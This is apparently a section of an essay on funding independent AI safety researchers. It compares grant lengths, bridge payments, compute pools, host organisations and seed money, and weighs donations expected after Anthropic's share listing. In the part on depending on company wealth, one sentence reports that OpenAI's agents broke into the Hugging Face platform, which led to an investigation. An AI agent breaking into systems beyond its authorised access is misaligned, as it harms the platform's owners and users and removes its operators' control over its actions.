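MATS may soon be able to do some of this without a lottery. *Impact Analyst* (2026) is a MATS job advert for someone to track fellows' careers and estimate what difference the programme makes. In it, MATS concedes that its view of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". MATS wanted the analyst to start by 1 December 2026, and the next cohort arrives in January, so MATS could still ask those fellows about their savings and preferred employers before they meet their mentors.

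## Choosing what to fund so that alumni can stay independent

A funder with $1 million to spend this winter has to choose among the main options without waiting years for the results of a lottery. Each option relieves a different problem.

### What $1 million buys

The table assumes that an independent researcher costs $100,000 a year, close to the Berkeley budget.

| Option | Price | What $1 million buys | Problem it relieves |
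|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month grants | $50,000 each | 20 grants | No income after a fellowship |
| Two-year grants | $200,000 each | 5 grants | Constant reapplying |
| Bridge payments | $15,000 for three months | 66 payments | Unpaid gaps between grants |
| Shared compute pool | $200,000 for an engineer, then $2.74 per H100-hour | 292,000 GPU-hours | Lack of compute and engineers |
| Host organisation | $200,000 to run it, then about $102,500 per researcher | Nearly 8 researchers for a year | No employee protections |
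| Seed money | $25,000 or $250,000 each | 40 small or 4 large starts | Too few salaried posts |

The costs of the engineer and of running the host are guesses. The GPU price comes from the index of completed rentals quoted earlier.

### Six months or two years

A funder can split ten years of research funding into 20 six-month grants or five two-year grants. If one applicant in five is excellent, as in the earlier example, 20 grants have a 99% chance of reaching at least one excellent applicant, compared with 67% for five. The shorter grants take more work to award, though. At the LTFF's old acceptance rate, a funder would read about 53 applications to make 20 grants and about 13 to make five.

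A first grant can lead to larger work. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, received an LTFF grant in 2022 and went on to found Apollo Research. But six-month grants fail when nobody funds the next six months. If a funder spent its whole budget on six-month grants for 20 researchers, all of them would need new money by the summer, and the funder would have none left.

Two-year grants let people attempt slower work. A researcher on two-year grants would also have funding 83% of the time, compared with 54% on six-month grants, if each decision takes three months and each application has a 37.4% chance of success, as in the earlier renewal calculation. Vanessa Kosoy received a two-year stipend, half of it from the LTFF, but one theorist's grant is not enough evidence to tell whether longer funding produces better research in general.

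A bad two-year grant wastes four times as much as a bad six-month one. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, mentions making the second half of a grant conditional on milestones as one way to limit this loss. The funder could then lose only $100,000 on a poor choice. The researcher would be a little less secure, but would know a year ahead what they had to do to get the rest of the money.

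### Bridge payments

At $5,000 a month, a bridge payment would cover the Berkeley researcher's basic spending of $4,500 and leave a little for tax.

If the next decision takes three months and has a 37.4% chance of success, about 25 of the 66 people bridged would get their grant in time, at a cost of $40,000 per successful researcher. For people with a 70% chance of renewal, the cost falls to about $21,400. Bridge funding is therefore good value for researchers with good results and a slow funder, but poor value for people whom funders keep rejecting. At the 37.4% success rate, about 41 people would still have no grant after three months, and some might have done better to start looking for a job sooner.

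The money would go further if successful researchers repaid the bridge from their next grant. The funder would get back about $375,000 from the first 66 payments, and by lending out repayments as they came in, it could eventually make about 106 payments. Lightcone's rule for replenishing direct grants works similarly. But a researcher who repays $15,000 from a $50,000 grant has less than five months of money left, so the next funder would need to allow for the repayment.

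No funder seems to run a standing scheme like this for individual alignment researchers. The bridge funding that Manifund recorded for Lyptus Research went to an organisation. A useful scheme would have to pay within a week or two, which rules out a full evaluation. It could instead pay anyone who had completed a grant satisfactorily and had another application pending.

A funder could also combine these three options. Ten six-month grants would cost $500,000. If two of the ten researchers proved excellent, two-year grants for both would cost $400,000, and the last $100,000 would pay for six bridges for the others. This tests half as many people as 20 short grants would, but it reserves money for the ones who do well. The funder would have to recognise them after a few months, which is hard when the research is slow. Fellows who have already finished a long extension are easier to judge,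 so the funder could offer some of them two years immediately.

### A shared compute pool

A pool can buy GPU time more cheaply than its members can. Researchers who each paid the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour would get about 283,000 H100-hours for $1 million. With the same budget, a pool that paid $2.74 an hour could hire an engineer for $200,000 and still buy about 292,000 hours, so the discount would cover the engineer's salary. A new pool might not buy enough to get that price.

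The pool's hours would cover 38 of the medium-sized reinforcement learning projects priced earlier. Thinking Machines Lab offers a commercial version of the same idea through its safety grants. One project it suggests would fine-tune models to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them. The first recipients have had their credits for two months at most, so it's too early to judge the results.

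A fellow with $8,000 of GPU time and no stipend will still run out of money for rent, and many projects need only a few thousand dollars of compute anyway. A compute pool would most help people who already have an income and want to train models. It wouldn't help anyone who needs to study a company's unreleased system.

### A host organisation

A host would put independent researchers on its payroll and let them choose their own projects. An $85,000 salary with benefits would cost about as much as the Berkeley grant. The researcher would get paid leave, a payslip to show a landlord and, in some cases, visa sponsorship. The same budget would fund nearly eight years of research instead of almost ten, because it would also have to cover a manager, accounts and legal advice.

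The MATS Residency is close to this model, but it is for experienced researchers and too new to have results. Foresight Institute hopes its network of hubs will stop compute, talent and decisions from concentrating in a few places. The hubs can reduce isolation, but a grant and office space are not equivalent to a job.

With $1 million, a host could promise its eight staff only one year. If nobody renewed the funding, all eight would lose their jobs on the same day, whereas eight people with separate grants would probably run out of money at different times. A host with 24 researchers and the same running costs would reduce overheads from about $25,000 per person to about $8,300, but it would need almost $2.7 million a year. It would also need someone capable of judging the research, and senior supervisors are scarce.

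### Seed money

Seed money is the only one of the six options that might create permanent posts. MATS is the most impressive example. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, on its first grant, made in 2019, of $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

Berger chose an example of his own organisation's success, and his account leaves out the seed grants that came to nothing. MATS also mainly produces people looking for jobs. A funder who wants to create more jobs would have to choose founders who plan to hire researchers.

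Suppose the funder writes 40 cheques for $25,000 each, and one in ten leads to an organisation that employs five people. The funder has then spent $1 million to help create 20 jobs, or $50,000 per job. But those jobs cost about $2 million a year to maintain, and other funders have to pay for them. If no other funders do, the new employees are no more secure than independent researchers.

### People or organisations

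EA Funds thinks small early grants matter more than this calculation suggests. When it launched the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants but far fewer ways to start an organisation. Large donations have to go to organisations that can hire people and run projects. If too few exist when the money arrives, much of it will go unspent or pay for weak work.

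EA Funds accepts that good founders are hard to find, but argues that the number of people who try depends on how much they must give up. A prospective founder usually has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. A quick $25,000 grant could let them run a pilot before they decide. EA Funds expects most of these grants to achieve little, and relies on a few big successes to justify the rest. It made this argument while asking for donations to fund the grants.

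Recent evidence suggests that people will come forward if someone offers help. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who wanted to found AI safety organisations. The first two days of advertising brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. A few days later, the organisers had 30 participants and had turned away people they considered very talented. But joining a two-week programme is much easier than running an organisation, and no one will know for at least a year how many of the 30 lasted as founders.

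Funding individuals directly lets them start work as soon as the money arrives, and it supports excellent researchers who may be bad at running an organisation. Hobbhahn's case also shows that a grant to one person can be the first step towards an organisation. The Transformative AI Fund accepts individuals for much the same reason, so its argument about the first cheque applies to them too. The second cheque is a harder choice when a successful researcher wants to keep working alone and the funder would prefer them to start hiring.

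Individual grants can also support research that no employer wants. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argued that jobs and funding both discourage ambitious alignment research, and praised people who had tried it even when it failed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that it depended on the research. He was glad the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain exactly how models compute their answers, had probably harmed the field by occupying so many talented people. This is a serious objection for a funder who simply wants more independent research, because a researcher could spend five years of independence on the wrong problem instead of a better one.

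A more common objection is that researchers get less done without supervision. Richard Möhn's account of dawdling and switching projects supports this, and employers in the MATS interviews doubted whether many fellows could work alone after three months. John Wentworth and Alexander Turner are counterexamples. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have compared similar researchers with and without supervisors.

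Even a large comparison of employees and independent researchers could mislead. Employers choose people they expect to do well, so employees might produce more even if supervision had no effect. Good independent researchers also get hired, which makes those who remain independent look worse. Much of the output is also hard to see. In a 2019 discussion of the LTFF, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one commenter noticed that most recent recipients of its grants for independent safety research had almost no public writing under their own names. Turner was one of two exceptions. The others might have been doing excellent work privately, but outsiders had no way to tell.

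A funder could test the effect of supervision cheaply. An hour a week with a senior researcher, about what a MATS mentor already gives, would cost $3,900 over six months at $150 an hour, or about 8% of a $50,000 grant. The funder could make 18 grants, randomly choose half of the recipients to be supervised, and ask reviewers to score everyone's work without knowing who had been supervised. With nine people in each group, the test would detect only a very large difference, but several funders could pool their results.

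### The money expected from Anthropic

All these sums would look small if even a little of Anthropic's new wealth reached independent researchers. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, after selling them to the first investors at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains where the donations would come from.

| Source | Value | When it could be spent |
|---|---|---|
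| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | About $112 billion at $83 a share | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

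The first three add up to $156 billion. They were worth about $144 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. Anthropic has already put its 5% stake into the Public Benefit Fund, but the founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

The dates depend on lockups, which stop existing shareholders from selling for a period after a listing. Most holders' lockups last up to 180 days and end by 17 May 2027, but the founders' can last a year. The hypothetical fellow's savings run out in early February, so even an employee who wanted to sell shares to pay for the fellow's research would probably be three months too late.

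Employees may then put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose recipients later, with no deadline for paying the money out. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the head of one company that provides such accounts, who expects young AI workers to give quickly. The historian Benjamin Soskis also expects urgency, but notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

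Stan reports Berger's estimate that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger made the estimate before Anthropic went public, and it also depended on OpenAI going public. Geneva Global, a philanthropy consultancy, predicts in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) that the AI money will change less than people think. It lists similar excitement in the past about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations.

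One-thousandth of the shares Anthropic employees have pledged is worth $23 million, which would support 230 independent alignment researchers for a year. Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' gifts three to one, so a $50,000 gift of shares from one of them would become $200,000, enough for a two-year grant.

### Why it may not reach individuals

The largest fund may not support independent researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the business because that work has commercial as well as public value. It suggests that Anthropic's fund could make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. Because the fund is a company that Anthropic owns, it has more freedom than a charity in choosing how to give. It could therefore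 pay independent researchers, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it will.

Employees' donations look more promising, since many employees care about AI safety. But global health and animal welfare charities are courting them too, and money for AI safety still has to go through people who can assess research. Hazell estimated in March that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, and he expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million.

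A grantmaker with $20 million could make ten grants of $2 million to organisations or 400 grants of $50,000 to individuals. Funding individuals would mean choosing about eight people a week for a year, and reading the applications of everyone who was rejected, so a busy grantmaker might understandably choose the organisations. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough but were rejected or delayed for lack of staff. He had become a grantmaker partly because it was the only AI safety job open to him and his savings were running out.

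Hiring more staff might not be enough. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. That supports EA Funds' view that new projects need early help, although a search for finished proposals could easily miss a fellow with a poster and a good idea.

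Some programmes usually make grants larger than one person needs. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals for about $10 million of mostly policy work, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. A full year's funding on the Berkeley budget would only just reach the bottom of that range.

Legal checks make small grants proportionally more expensive. If the checks cost $2,000 per grant, they add 4% to the cost of a $50,000 grant and 0.1% to the cost of a $2 million one. American tax law also penalises donor-advised funds that pay individuals directly, so an Anthropic employee who wants to support a former fellow from one has to give through a charity.

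Regranting platforms can deal with some of this. Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% in total. The funder with $1 million could pay for 19 six-month grants through it instead of 20, without hiring anyone to read applications. Donors can see how the platform would divide their money before they commit any. An employee with $200,000 to give could use the same service.

### Depending on company wealth

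Researchers may hesitate to criticise a company if their funding comes from its shares. Stan describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because its funding rises and falls with the value of the companies it examines. OpenAI asked Redwood Research, among other groups, to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic.

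*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* article in which Moskovitz calls for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. He plainly feels free to criticise the company, but he is a billionaire. A researcher with two months of savings risks more by criticising it, particularly if their donor works there and will decide on their next grant.

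Donors can reduce that pressure by giving through a fund that has several sources of money and makes its own decisions. Two-year grants also help, because a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result in the third month still has 21 months of pay. For some alumni, the alternative to a grant from an Anthropic employee is a job at Anthropic, where they would need the company's approval to publish, so the grant leaves them considerably freer.

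A fall in share prices is harder to avoid. Chen asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case a crash would hit several supposedly separate funders at once.

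Suppose a donor promises five researchers $100,000 a year for two years, pays the first year in cash and keeps the second year's $500,000 in Anthropic shares. If the shares fell 80%, they would pay for only one researcher. AI companies would probably be cutting jobs at the same time, so the other four would have fewer places to go. The donor can prevent this by selling enough shares to cover both years as soon as the lockup allows. The donor would miss any later rise in the price, but the researchers could rely on the promise.

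One of Chen's respondents wondered whether a crash would matter much, since money for safety is worth less if AI progress has stalled. That holds if the companies fail because their technology disappoints. Chen pointed out that a government might instead shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system. Dangerous AI development would then continue while the money for studying it disappeared.

Public money such as the UK-led Alignment Project's doesn't depend directly on AI shares, though governments have their own priorities and may cut budgets. An animal charity director interviewed by Pollard said effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, had learned not to rely too much on any one funder. He expected medium-sized donors to be especially important. For independent researchers, twenty employees who each give $50,000 are safer than one founder who gives $1 million,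 but only if the twenty don't all keep their donations in the same company's shares.
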